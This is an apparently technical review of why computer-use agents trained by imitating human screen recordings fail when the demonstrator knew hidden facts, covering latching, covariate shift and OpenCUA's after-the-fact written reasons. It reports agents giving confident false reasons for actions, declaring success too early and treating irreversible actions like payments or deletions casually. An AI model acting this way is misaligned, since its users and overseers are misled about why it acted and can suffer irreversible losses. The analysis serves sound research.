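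These constructed cases show the worst that can happen, and typical losses may be much smaller. Kumor and colleagues drew 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In the diagram where a later action repairs an earlier one, their choice of inputs gave an average error of 0.04%, about the level of sampling noise, while using every available input gave 0.26%. In the diagram where perfect imitation was impossible, the average error was only 0.19%. A failed test therefore means that imitation could go badly wrong, but we can't tell from it how large the error will be.

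### Who would draw the diagram for a screen recording?

Both tests need a correct causal diagram. Kumor and colleagues list this as a limitation and call it a fundamental requirement for acting in a world with hidden variables. Such a diagram can be hard to check. In the first highway example, whether imitation is possible depends on a single arrow from the tail light to the outcome, and the drone records neither. The recorded speeds and positions are the same with or without the arrow, so one couldn't tell from any amount of footage which diagram is right.

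Screen recordings raise the same problem. Someone would first have to turn the pixels into named variables, such as the supplier, the amount and the payment status. Some of the arrows are easy to check in software, because a developer can change one field and see what a button then does. The clerk could list what she reacted to outside the software, although she may not remember everything. Someone who knows the business would then have to say which of those things also affect whether the result is right.

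This might be practical for one well-understood routine, but hardly for a general agent trained on tens of thousands of different tasks. A cautious developer could assume that some unknown factor affects both the action and the outcome in every task, but then every task would fail the test.

A rough diagram could still help a developer decide what to record. A factor that affects both the clerk's choice and the result is worth a note or an extra field, while one that affects only her choice, such as her favourite printer, can stay hidden.

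### When the mix of cases changes

The tests described so far assume that the agent will work in the same conditions as the expert. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the hidden factor is more or less common in use than it was in the recordings. The paper calls this factor the context and assumes that the agent can see it once the agent is in use. In an office, this could happen if the company added a field for it to the screen after the recording period. The agent would then know the context of each new case, but not of any recorded one.

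Their simplest example has two contexts and two actions, say pressing button B or button C. The expert presses B in context 1 and C in context 2. Suppose the recordings show B 70% of the time, and context 1 makes up 70% of the cases the agent now meets. If the recordings had the same mix of contexts, the expert's rule reproduces the 70%, while the reverse rule would give 30%. But if nobody knows the mix in the recordings, the reverse rule fits just as well, because context 1 might have made up only 30% of the recorded cases. The reverse rule presses the wrong button every time, and as with the clerk's invoices, more recordings would not help.

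Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that when the context doesn't affect what the environment does next and there are at least as many contexts as actions, some pairs of policies fit the same recordings. Either policy in such a pair could be the best or the worst possible, depending on a reward that the recordings don't contain.

But if the context affects how to reach the goal and not what the goal is, every policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies is optimal, as long as the recordings cover every context the agent will meet. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a small maze, where the recordings left out the positions of the walls but the agent could see them when it moved. The agent did about equally well whether or not the typical wall layout had changed. A rearranged menu in office software is like a moved wall. A dispute with a supplier changes which result is right, so it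 is more like the two buttons.

They also tested imitation in a simulated recommender system, using 100 recordings from an expert who knew each user's interests. When the mix of users was the same as in the recordings, the imitator reached the best possible score. Its score fell as the mix changed, and when the mix was fully reversed, it learned one of the worst possible policies. The imitation measure used in training still indicated success, so a developer who monitored only that measure would have missed the failure.

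Access to rewards changes the conclusion, because the agent can then try both rules and see which one earns more reward. In the example with two buttons, one press in each context would be enough to identify the right rule. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses the recordings as well as rewards. It reweights whole recordings so that their mix of cases is closer to what the agent meets, and it rewards the agent for behaving like the reweighted set. They prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy, but not that the recordings make learning faster. In four simulated care tasks, including feeding and dressing a patient, agents that learned from both recordings and rewards did better than agents that learned from rewards alone.

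Developers of computer-use agents often have a reward from a program that checks the final state of the computer. But such a check would need the list of disputed suppliers, and a developer who had that list could simply give it to the agent.

### Noise that nobody sees

Shao and colleagues, whose airline example separated events that the experts knew about from costs that they did not, start from cases where an exact match is impossible and try to make the gap small. They model each recorded action as

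a = π_E(s, u°) + u^ε

where π_E is the expert's policy, s is the recorded situation, u° is what only the expert sees, and u^ε is noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. In the airline example, operating costs are the noise. They raise the ticket price and lower the recorded profit, so high prices and low profits appear together for a reason that has nothing to do with the expert's judgement. Plain cloning would treat that pattern as part of the expert's policy.

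Economists handle this kind of problem with an instrument, a variable that shifts the suspected cause, is unrelated to the hidden factor, and affects the outcome only through that cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* illustrates this with airline ticket sales. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so a learner might conclude that high prices increase sales. Fuel costs also move prices, but they don't change how many people want to fly. If sales fall when fuel costs push prices up, the higher prices caused the drop.

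Shao and colleagues use the earlier part of each recording as the instrument. They assume that the noise at any moment is unrelated to the noise k steps before. The history up to that earlier point, h(t−k), then tells one nothing about the current noise, but it still helps to predict the current situation. The policy π they look for satisfies

E[a(t) − π(h(t)) | h(t−k)] = 0

which means that its errors average out to zero for every possible earlier history. Their algorithm first trains a model to generate the latest k steps from the earlier history. It then trains the policy on these generated steps, because the real ones would bring the noise back in.

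They prove that over T steps the imitator's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

T²(cεν + 2δ)

Here ε is the error left after training, ν is larger when the instrument is weaker, and c depends on the shape of the noise. The last term, δ, measures how much of the expert's private information cannot be inferred from the history. More data can reduce ε but not δ.

The experiments used the ticket-pricing simulation and three simulated robots that had to move at a changing target speed known only to the expert. Each imitator learned from 40 recordings of 500 steps. The new method outperformed the alternatives in every task, while plain cloning did little better than random in ticket pricing, even with access to the history. In the robot tasks, however, the experimenters had rescaled the recorded positions according to the target speed so that the history would contain evidence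 of it, and real recordings may contain no such evidence.

The method also needs a value for k, which Shao and colleagues say generally can't be confirmed from the data. They tested the effect of guessing too low when the true value was 10. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and a score of 1 matches an expert without noise.

| Value of k given to the method | Simulated running robot | Ticket pricing |
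|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Overestimating k is safer than underestimating it, since any value above the true one still gives a valid instrument. But as k grows, the instrument gets weaker and the earlier history reveals less about what the expert currently knows. In ticket pricing with a true k of 20, the method did about as well as one that ignores the expert's private information.

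These assumptions suit prices and motor forces better than clicks, because noise can add two dollars to a price but can't add a small amount to a choice between "approve" and "hold". Shao and colleagues suggest a way to convert the policy's output into separate choices, but their analysis of the error assumes continuous actions. Office recordings may also contain little of this noise, since people usually click what they mean to, except when they slip or the screen lags.

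For most office tasks, the larger problem is therefore δ, the private information that the history doesn't reveal. The clerk's history does reveal some of her private information. If she has just held two invoices from one supplier, a third from the same supplier is probably disputed too. But when the agent works alone, the earlier decisions in its history are its own, so they don't reflect what she learned from her phone calls.

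## Repeating one's own mistakes: the hidden-prize experiments

Suppose that each of the clerk's disputes covers everything a supplier sends. In her recordings, she then treats all of a supplier's later invoices the same way as the first, whether she holds it or approves it. A model that predicts her decisions learns this pattern, which is reliable because her first decision shows whether she has had a phone call. When the model works alone, it approves a new supplier's first invoice with no evidence about whether it is disputed. With that approval in its history, it approves the next four as confidently as if the clerk had approved the first one herself.

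This is latching, which differs from the copycat problem, where a learner repeats itself even when the right cue is on the screen. Latching occurs only when a relevant fact is hidden from the learner. It can affect even a model that predicts the expert as well as any model could, so more recordings or a larger network won't remove it.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduced the problem to two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box she opened and what she found, but not what she knew beforehand.

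The model predicts the expert well. Before she acts, it gives each box a 50% chance of holding the prize. Once she opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because she always opens the box with the prize.

Now the model has to choose for itself. It gives each box a 50% chance of holding the prize, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it did with the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, even though the real chance is still one half. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

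Write θ for the location of the prize and a for the box opened. The model can update its estimate of θ in two ways:

counting the action as the expert's: P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ)

treating the action as an intervention: P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The sign ∝ means that the values still need rescaling to add up to 1. The factor P(a | θ) is the chance that an expert who knows θ would choose a. It belongs in the first line because the expert's choice depended on her knowledge. The model's choice came from a random draw, so its update must omit the factor. An agent can't learn from the fact that it took an action, but it can learn from the action's effects. For example, if the model finds a frog in box 1, it knows that the prize is in box 2.

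Language models face this situation constantly, because each word they generate becomes part of their input. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Because the people who wrote its training text usually had some reason for naming an author, the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeats the claim in later text. A computer-use agent reads its own recent responses in much the same way. Deleting those responses from its input might not help much, because the next screenshot would still show their effects, such as an invoice marked "approved".

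### Five arms and unreliable feedback

A model that makes a single choice only becomes overconfident, but one that has to choose repeatedly starts to repeat its own mistakes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, using a game from Ortega's group called the causal bandit. In a bandit game, a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. This version has five arms, one of which is correct for the whole episode. After each pull, the player gets a plus or a minus to indicate whether the arm was correct, but this feedback is sometimes wrong. The expert knows the correct arm but occasionally pulls another by accident. The learner sees only the pulls and the feedback.

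After a series of pulls a₁, a₂, … with feedback o₁, o₂, …, the learner can estimate the chance that arm c is correct in either of two ways:

off-policy: p(c | history) ∝ p(c) × Πᵢ π_E(aᵢ | c) × P(oᵢ | c, aᵢ)

on-policy: p(c | history) ∝ p(c) × Πᵢ P(oᵢ | c, aᵢ)

Π multiplies the terms for all pulls so far, and π_E(a | c) is the probability that the expert pulls arm a when arm c is correct. The formulas differ only in whether they include π_E(a | c). An off-policy learner includes it because the expert made every pull in its training data. Each learner then chooses an arm using the expert's probabilities, averaged over its own estimate of which arm is correct.

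Suppose the expert pulls the correct arm 90% of the time and each wrong arm 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 20% of the time. The learner starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being correct, pulls arm 3 at random and gets a minus.

| Learner | If arm 3 is correct | If a given other arm is correct | Chance that arm 3 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036 | 0.2 × 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.004 | 0.036 / (0.036 + 4 × 0.004) = 69% |
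| On-policy | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.04 / (0.04 + 4 × 0.16) = 6% |

A minus after pulling arm 3 should lower the probability that arm 3 is correct. The on-policy learner's estimate falls from 20% to 6%, but the off-policy learner's more than triples. An expert is 36 times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is correct as when it is wrong (0.9 ÷ 0.025), while a minus is only 4 times as likely when the arm is wrong. Each failed pull therefore multiplies the off-policy learner's odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 36 ÷ 4 = 9. Its estimate reaches 95% after a second failure on the same arm and 99.5% after a third. The on-policy learner's would fall to 1.5% and then 0.4%, but by then it has probably switched to other arms.

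Ortega and colleagues ran a version with a less reliable expert, who chose the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. The best arm paid out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. If the learner counts its own actions as the expert's, an unrewarded pull still doubles the odds that the arm just pulled is the best one, because the pull multiplies those odds by 6 and the missing reward divides them by 3. The researchers printed three runs of 20 rounds for each type of learner. When the learner counted its actions as the expert's, one run settled on the best arm, and the other two chose it once in 40 pulls combined. When the learner treated its actions as interventions, it chose the best arm in 9 of its first 30 pulls (ten from each run) and in 25 of its last 30.

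### A sharp boundary

Swamy and colleagues varied both error rates and ran each combination for 2,000 steps, averaging over 100 trials. The on-policy learner matched the expert except where the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The off-policy learner either matched the expert or failed badly, and a slight change in either error rate could switch the outcome. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in one episode out of five.

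The arithmetic above suggests why the change is so sudden. Consider a learner that keeps pulling one wrong arm. It escapes only if, on average, the feedback counts for more than the false evidence from its own pulls. If ε is the share of feedback that is wrong, this means

(1 − 2ε) × ln((1 − ε) / ε) > ln 36

which holds only when less than about 2.3% of the feedback is wrong. On one side of that value the false evidence builds up with every pull, and on the other side the true evidence does.

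The problem gets worse as the expert becomes more accurate. With an expert who is right only 60% of the time, ln 6 replaces ln 36, and the learner can escape even when nearly 10% of its feedback is wrong. Swamy and colleagues also found that the off-policy learner succeeded over a wider range of feedback errors as the expert made more mistakes. They attribute this to the growing overlap between the expert's histories and the learner's. A developer who keeps only the most accurate demonstrations could therefore make latching more likely.

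### Labels for the learner's own choices

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. The agent draws an action from its own probabilities and carries it out. An expert who knows the hidden fact then names the action she would have taken at that point. The training penalty from behavioural cloning is applied to her action, not the agent's. The agent's action stays in the history, right or wrong, and the next round continues from there.

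In the clerk's case, the agent would approve the first invoice from many suppliers without knowing anything about them, and the clerk would say what she would do with the second. If 10% of the suppliers are in dispute, she would hold 10% of the second invoices, because the agent's approvals didn't depend on which suppliers were in dispute. The agent would learn to expect a hold 10% of the time after its own approval, rather than the 0% it would learn from her recordings. Ortega and colleagues prove that training a flexible enough network this way leads to the probabilities that treat past actions as interventions.

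DAgger has nearly the same effect, although it was designed to use expert labels for a different problem, the learner's drift into unfamiliar situations. That problem shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but when the expert knows something the learner can't see, the error remains however good the predictions are.

Recordings alone can't provide these labels. If the agent approves an invoice that the clerk held, her recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A developer might fill in the rest from another recording that begins with an approval, but that recording involves a supplier without a dispute, so the hidden fact would change halfway through. Ortega and colleagues point out that this difficulty remains even if the data contain every possible sequence. Solving it would require assumptions about what the hidden factor could be. In 2021 they described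 learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

Swamy and colleagues compared DAgger with behavioural cloning on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. In each episode the robot had to run at a randomly chosen target speed, initially given only to the expert. The HalfCheetah learner could observe whether it was running above or below the target speed, while the Ant learner received no information about the target until step 200, when it was given the exact speed. They trained two versions of each method, one using only the current state and the other using the last five states and four actions. All learners started from 25 expert recordings, and DAgger then added nine rounds of labelled runs.

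On both robots, cloning did poorly without history and even worse with it. It needed history to work out the target, but when given history it latched onto its own past actions. Adding history did not sharply hurt DAgger, and eventually improved its predictions of the expert's actions during its own runs. When the target speed appeared in the Ant task, every method's error fell, and DAgger's fell the most.

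The robot tests are weaker evidence than the bandit experiment because their results are averages over only four training runs. A running robot's successive actions are also very similar, so the copycat problem may have caused part of the harm. History does not always hurt cloning, since a second frame usually helped in the tests by Wen and colleagues.

### What the theorems promise

Swamy and colleagues also prove limits on how far a learner can fall behind. They measure the gap between the expert's average reward per step and the learner's, as the length of the episode grows without end:

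on-policy, with expert labels: gap ≤ H × ε_on

on-policy, matching rewards: gap ≤ ε_rew

off-policy: gap ≤ Σₜ (ε_off(t) + δ(t))

Here ε_on is the error that remains late in the episode on histories the learner produced itself. H is the most reward the expert could lose in recovering from a single mistake. The second line covers methods that run the learner in its environment and adjust it until it scores like the expert on every reward function under consideration, and ε_rew is the remaining difference in score. In the third line, ε_off(t) is the error at step t on the expert's histories, and δ(t) measures the information still missing from the history at that step.

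An on-policy learner can therefore make early mistakes and still catch up. The off-policy limit adds up every error from the first step onwards, and the sum can exceed the largest possible gap, in which case the limit guarantees nothing.

The proof that such a failure can happen uses a learner at the top of a cliff. At step t the learner steps off with probability 1/(t + 1), and once at the bottom it stays there without reward. Its error per step shrinks towards zero, yet the chance that it is still at the top after T steps is only 1/(T + 1), or 1% after 99 steps. The learner fails because it can't undo a mistake, even though nothing is hidden in this example.

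For the gap to close completely, the context must be identifiable, meaning that a long enough history reveals what the expert knew, or at least the part that affects the rewards. Early errors must also be recoverable, so that H stays small. Finally, the network must be able to represent a policy that uses the history.

### Where office work breaks the conditions

The clerk's phone call breaks the first condition, because the screen shows "approved" after the agent approves an invoice whether or not there is a dispute. Bandit feedback that is wrong half of the time has the same problem, since it looks the same for every arm. Counterfactual teaching would leave the agent at 10% for every supplier, however many invoices it had processed. The agent would no longer mistake its first approval for knowledge, but it still wouldn't know about the dispute. It may not make fewer mistakes on average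 either, since both learners are right 20% of the time in the five-arm game with useless feedback. Unlike a latched agent, though, it would know it was unsure and so have a reason to ask.

*PAST* (2026) proves that a student may learn nothing even from a perfect teacher. In the proof, a student writes a string of T random zeros and ones, which counts as correct if all the symbols are the same. The teacher knows the last symbol of the student's string and recommends it at every position, so it would always succeed by following its own advice. But the student can't see that symbol in advance, so from its point of view the teacher recommends zero half of the time and one half of the time. The student already chooses each symbol half of the time, so training doesn't change its behavior, and for ten symbols it succeeds about once in 512 attempts.

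The student could have solved its task by repeating its first symbol. Cloning the teacher's strings would have taught it to do this, since each string is all zeros or all ones. So repetition is not always a mistake. For example, an agent that doesn't know whether a manager prefers hyphens or underscores in file names should probably still use the same one throughout a folder.

Similar trouble arises when a language model (the student) learns from a copy of itself (the teacher) that has extra information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, concludes that the extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives, and harmful if the student would have to assume it. The review also notes that a teacher who already knows the answer stops hesitating. Similarly, a clerk labeling an agent's screens would write "hold" at once and never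 "look up the supplier first", because she doesn't need to look anything up.

Payments break the second condition. An agent that approves a payment to see what happens has already sent the money, whereas a bandit player who pulls the wrong arm can pull another. H is small for a wrong spreadsheet filter, which takes one click to remove, but getting a payment back may take weeks or be impossible. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) lists treating irreversible actions like ordinary ones among the failures of computer-use agents, which may press "Confirm Delete" as readily as "Next". The condition is easier to meet where software offers an undo function or a draft mode.

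The guarantees also apply to an average over an endless episode, but office tasks are short. In Ortega's printed runs, the learner that handled its actions correctly still chose a wrong arm in 21 of its first 30 pulls. If the clerk's agent sees a supplier only once, it has no later invoices on which to make up for early mistakes.

### Two replies

One reply is that latching can't occur without a hidden factor, as Ortega and colleagues say. If the model can see where the prize is, its own choice gives it no further information, and both ways of updating give the same answer. The effect is also small when observations quickly reveal what the expert knew. Much computer work may be like this, since the user states the task and the screen shows most of what matters.

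An experiment by Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, fits this reply. They trained a language model on 32,000 recorded bandit games played by a standard algorithm, which saw only the past pulls and rewards that the model could also see. With plain imitation, the model performed about as well as the algorithm, even though it had to continue from its own choices.

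Douglas and colleagues reply that developers can remove the error afterwards by training the model on its own attempts, with no expert present. They tested this with a 15-switch padlock. The first ten settings of the code are the same in every game and the last five are random. The experts in the recordings know the whole code and never set a switch wrongly, so a model trained on them predicts that the lock will open once it has set the last switches. They then let the model play, labelled which of its attempts had failed, and trained it further. Their measure of delusion, which compares the predicted chance that the lock opens with the true chance, fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

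The share of correct solutions rose only slightly, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model no longer wrongly predicted success, but it had not become much better at finding the code. The extra training took 2,000 steps, as many as the original training. It was efficient only compared with learning the whole game by trial and error, since a model trained for 4,000 steps on randomly played games found the correct solution 0.05% of the time. Douglas and colleagues analysed only hidden facts that matter for a single step, and they left tests on full-scale language models to later work.

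A failed attempt on a padlock is also obvious at once, whereas the clerk's agent would need someone to tell it, perhaps weeks later, which payments had been mistakes. Training by reward can also make models get stuck in a different way. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on bandit games earned more overall than untrained ones, but they more often abandoned the best arm permanently.

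### Do language-model agents latch?

Small language models tend to repeat actions they see in their history. Schmied and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models histories of random pulls on a ten-armed bandit, with the last pull repeated up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when that action had earned low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it still settled too early on the best arm it had tried. Further training with rewards reduced the smaller model's rate from 70% to 35% for actions repeated at most ten times, but the rate stayed high for actions repeated many more times. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the tendency comes from supervised pre-training and compare it to copying in behavioural cloning.

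*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) looked at how models respond to their own past errors rather than their past choices. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though an answer counted as right if it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had the same problem.

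Nothing was hidden in this task, so it does not test latching as Ortega and colleagues define it. The results may still be related to latching, because a text full of errors usually has a careless author, and a model that treats its own errors as evidence about the author will predict more of them. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model produces the most likely continuation of its context.

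Models that reason at length before answering may avoid this problem. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reward training may have made these models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that removing old reasoning from the input may have weakened its influence. However, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that failed attempts in the input lowered performance by 10% to 20% across 11 models and 8 reasoning tasks, and that the new answers contained errors similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. Telling the models about the errors did not fully remove the effect.

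The closest evidence for computer use comes from *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026), which tested three models, all small enough to run locally, on OSWorld desktop tasks. Two general-purpose Qwen models exactly repeated their previous action in 32% and 30% of steps. One agent kept pressing the paste shortcut although the clipboard was empty. Even after a written message that it was stuck in a loop, the larger Qwen model repeated the same action 61.5% of the time.

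Some of their other results fit latching less well. OpenCUA-7B, a model trained on human demonstrations, repeated itself in only 7% of steps. If cloning people were the main cause of loops, we would expect it to repeat itself more often than the general-purpose models, although the three differ in many other ways. Lee and Choi also sampled four alternative actions from models stuck in a loop, and in 47.7% of cases all four were different. A learner that had latched as firmly as the one in the bandit would almost always give the same action again. OpenCUA more often failed by announcing too early that it had finished. That resembles the padlock model, which predicted success because the experts' actions had always led to it, but nobody has shown that the early announcements have the same cause.

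Loops can also come from the software around the model. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes an agent whose screenshot tool closed a drop-down menu before the agent could choose an option. The agent kept reopening the menu and taking another screenshot, which closed it again. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that 12.4% of one model's runs contained the same call at least three times in a row, but such counts don't show whether the repetition came from a software fault like this one or from latching.

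None of these studies withheld a fact that the demonstrators had known, so none tests the theory directly. The clerk's invoices could. A tester could toss a coin to choose the agent's answer on a supplier's first invoice, leave everything else on the screen unchanged, and see whether the agent's answer on the second invoice depends on the toss. The tester could then show the agent the same history with the first answer marked as the clerk's. Following the clerk's answer would be sensible, because she might have learned something in a phone call that the agent can't see. But an agent that follows the coin-chosen answer just as closely has latched.

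## Training on human clicks with reasons written afterwards: OpenCUA

The clerk's recording shows that she pressed "hold" but not why. Many developers fill such gaps by having a language model write a reason for each recorded step, then training the agent to produce the reason along with the action. The model writes these reasons after the fact, without input from the person who acted. OpenCUA, whose recorder the first section described, is a large and openly documented example. Its agents did much better once their training included such text. But the model bases its reasons on the recording, which doesn't include the clerk's phone calls.

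### Who made the recordings

Wang and colleagues spent six months collecting their 22,625 tasks from more than 600 people, including students, crowd workers and staff of annotation companies. About 12,000 of the tasks ran on Windows, 5,000 on macOS and 5,000 on Ubuntu. The annotators chose their own tasks, using a list of about 200 applications and websites. Reviewers rejected tasks with fewer than five steps and any that contained private information. The recordings cost about $20,000, and the written reasons added about 60 cents per task.

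These conditions probably made hidden context less common than it is in an office. Someone who makes up a task to record it isn't responding to a phone call from an angry supplier, and the privacy rule excludes much of the correspondence behind real decisions. The annotators' memories and preferences could still affect what they did.

In VentureBeat's *OpenCUA's open source computer-use agents rival proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic*, one of the developers suggests that businesses record their own workflows and run the same process on them, so they wouldn't have to write the reasoning by hand. But employees doing their real jobs rely on far more hidden context than OpenCUA's demonstrators did, so the model would have to explain many more actions whose reasons it can't see.

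### From a click to a training example

Once the recorder has reduced the raw signals to actions paired with screenshots, a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, does three jobs.

The generator writes the reasoning. It receives the task, the earlier actions, the screenshots and the recorded action as a line of code. A red marker shows where the person clicked, and an extra image enlarges that part of the screen. According to the project's documentation, as reproduced by the company FriendliAI, the reasoning should include a reflection on the previous action, an explanation of the current one based on the screen and the history, possible alternatives, and a prediction of the next screen.

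As the reflector, the model compares the screens before and after each step and checks that the action matches the written text. If it judges a step wrong or redundant, training skips it. As the summariser, it rewrites vague task descriptions to fit the recording more precisely, which is a mild form of guessing the goal from the actions.

The finished text can have three parts, followed by the code for the action: a description of the screen, a thought, and a one-line statement of the action. The agent trains on examples with one, two or all three parts, and the training penalty covers the whole reply, including the thought. The generator works back from a known click to a reason, whereas the agent has to write the reason before choosing the click.

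In one published example, the annotator had to take the first word of the second paragraph in a travel document, look it up on Wikipedia, and add the description as a footnote. The annotator copied "Travelers", switched to a browser tab with an old search for "gpt", and clicked on the search box. The written thought includes a list of the progress so far, the observation that the box still contains "gpt", and a plan to replace it with "Travelers Wikipedia".

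Almost everything that justifies this click is in the task or on the screen. The thought also includes the claim that the click is the most efficient next action, although the annotator may never have compared it with other actions. That claim is harmless here because any competent person would have clicked for much the same reason.

### What the writing model is told

Two papers from 2026 include their full instructions for writing thoughts. In *Towards Scalable Lightweight GUI Agents via Multi-role Orchestration*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the goal, the earlier actions, the previous thought, the screenshot and the recorded action, and ask it to explain why the current step should be that action. The model must write in the first person, as though talking to itself, and must never mention that it was given the action, so readers can't tell from the finished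 thought that the action came first.

In *Learning with Challenges*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to write a thought "that a good GUI agent could have BEFORE taking this action". The thought must be consistent with the action and should cite visible evidence, such as the text on a button, where possible. They also show the model the screen that followed the action, so it can use the result to explain the choice. The recorded actions in this project come from another model exploring phone apps, so there are no human reasons to recover. But if a developer used the same instruction on the clerk's recordings, the model would only have to supply a reason someone could have had, which is easier than supplying her actual reason.

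Neither set of instructions covers what the model should write when the screen does not explain the action. An honest answer, such as "nothing here shows why this invoice should be held", would also fit poorly with the requirement that the thought lead to the action.

Later filtering can favour text that merely sounds like an explanation. Wu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-CIDER*, turn recorded phone tasks into written explanations, working from text descriptions of the screens before and after each action. They then keep each explanation with probability

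g = 1/(1 + αd) + λf × (1 − 1/(1 + αd))

where d is a score meant to capture how redundant the explanation is, f rises with the number of words such as "because", "if" and "due to", and α and λ are settings. If αd = 1 and λ = 0.5, an explanation without such words has a 50% chance of staying in the data, and one full of them has nearly 75%. The formula does not check whether what follows "because" is true.

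### One click on "hold"

No published recording contains the clerk's invoices, so this example is an inference from how OpenCUA's process works. A supplier calls the clerk to discuss an overcharge. She opens the supplier's $12,400 invoice and clicks "hold". The recorder would save the click, the screen and her description of the task, "process today's invoices".

The generator receives the screenshot with a red marker on the "hold" button. It has to explain the click from what is visible, and the largest number on the screen is the invoice amount. It might write, "This invoice is much larger than the others, so I should hold it for review." The reflector confirms that the status changed from "pending" to "held" and that the text fits the click. The example passes, and the agent is trained to write that sentence and then click "hold".

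The reflector could also make the opposite mistake, treating the hold as an error and dropping the step because nothing visible is wrong with the invoice. Actions that depend most on hidden context may be the most likely to look like mistakes. If the reflector dropped half of the clerk's 80 holds on large invoices, the remaining data would show her holding 40 of 160, or 25%, instead of the true 40%.

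When the example passes, the written reason changes where the agent's uncertainty appears. Let r be the reason, a the action, and s everything the agent observes. The training penalty splits into two parts:

−ln π(r, a | s) = −ln π(r | s) − ln π(a | r, s)

Suppose the generator explains each hold on a large invoice by its size, and each approval of one by saying that the details look in order. Without written reasons, the best possible agent has an average penalty of about 0.67 on these 200 actions, because they split 40% to 60% and it can't tell which invoices get which action. With written reasons, the penalty on the action falls almost to zero, because the agent can predict the action from the reason. The agent instead incurs the 0.67 when predicting which reason will be given, plus any penalty for predicting its exact wording.

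If the agent samples its reply, it still holds about 40% of large invoices, no more accurately than before. But it is nearly certain by the time it clicks, so a developer who measured its confidence in the click would see no sign of doubt. Wang and colleagues ran their evaluations at temperature zero, which always picks the most likely next word. The agent would then probably write that every large invoice looks in order and approve them all, including the disputed ones.

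The agent also has no good way to express doubt through its actions. OpenCUA's action list includes clicking, typing, scrolling, waiting and ending the task with "success" or "failure", but no action for asking the user a question.

### The case for written reasons

Developers have good grounds for adding written reasons to the recordings. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on about 27,000 recordings with only screenshots and actions, it completed 4.4% of the desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. With their full method and the same number of recordings, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 18.5%. The full method also changed the mix of training data, among other things, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the written reasons.

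A narrower comparison used 17,000 recordings and changed only the style of reasoning. The agent trained on short thoughts had a success rate of 11.5%, and the one trained on longer thoughts that also reflected on earlier steps had a success rate of 15.3%. Both agents trained on reasons written afterwards, so the test shows the value of better reasons but not whether training with reasons is better than training without them. The researchers suspect the gain came from better self-correction.

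Another test varied what the finished agent wrote before acting.

| What the agent writes at each step | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| The action only | 16.9% |
| A thought and the action | 18.5% |
| A description of the screen, a thought and the action | 17.6% |

Writing a thought helped by only 1.6 points at this stage, so much of the benefit may come from training on thoughts rather than from writing them during the task. The screen descriptions tended to include many irrelevant elements, which the researchers think may have misled the agent. They also found no benefit from including earlier thoughts in the agent's history, and kept only the short action statements. This should limit the damage from an invented reason, since the agent doesn't reread its full earlier thoughts at the next step.

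One published OpenCUA run shows both the benefit and the risk of written reasoning. The agent had to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. It reached the right settings page but missed the "Developer mode" switch, went to the online store, and clicked "Sign In", giving the false reason that signing in was necessary. On the next screen it questioned whether it needed to sign in, went back, found the switch and finished the task. The written reasoning probably helped the agent recover, but it also included a confident justification for the wrong click. Language models produce false explanations without this kind of training too, so the run can't show where the agent learned to do this.

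Reasons written afterwards arguably don't create the underlying problem, since an agent trained only on the clerk's clicks would also learn to associate large amounts with holding. That agent would give no reason, whereas one that writes "held because the amount is large" at least gives her employer a stated reason it can dispute. This helps only if the stated reason is what drives the click. An agent might respond to the supplier's name and still write about the amount, because the generated reasons it was trained on usually did.

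### How OpenCUA compares with newer agents

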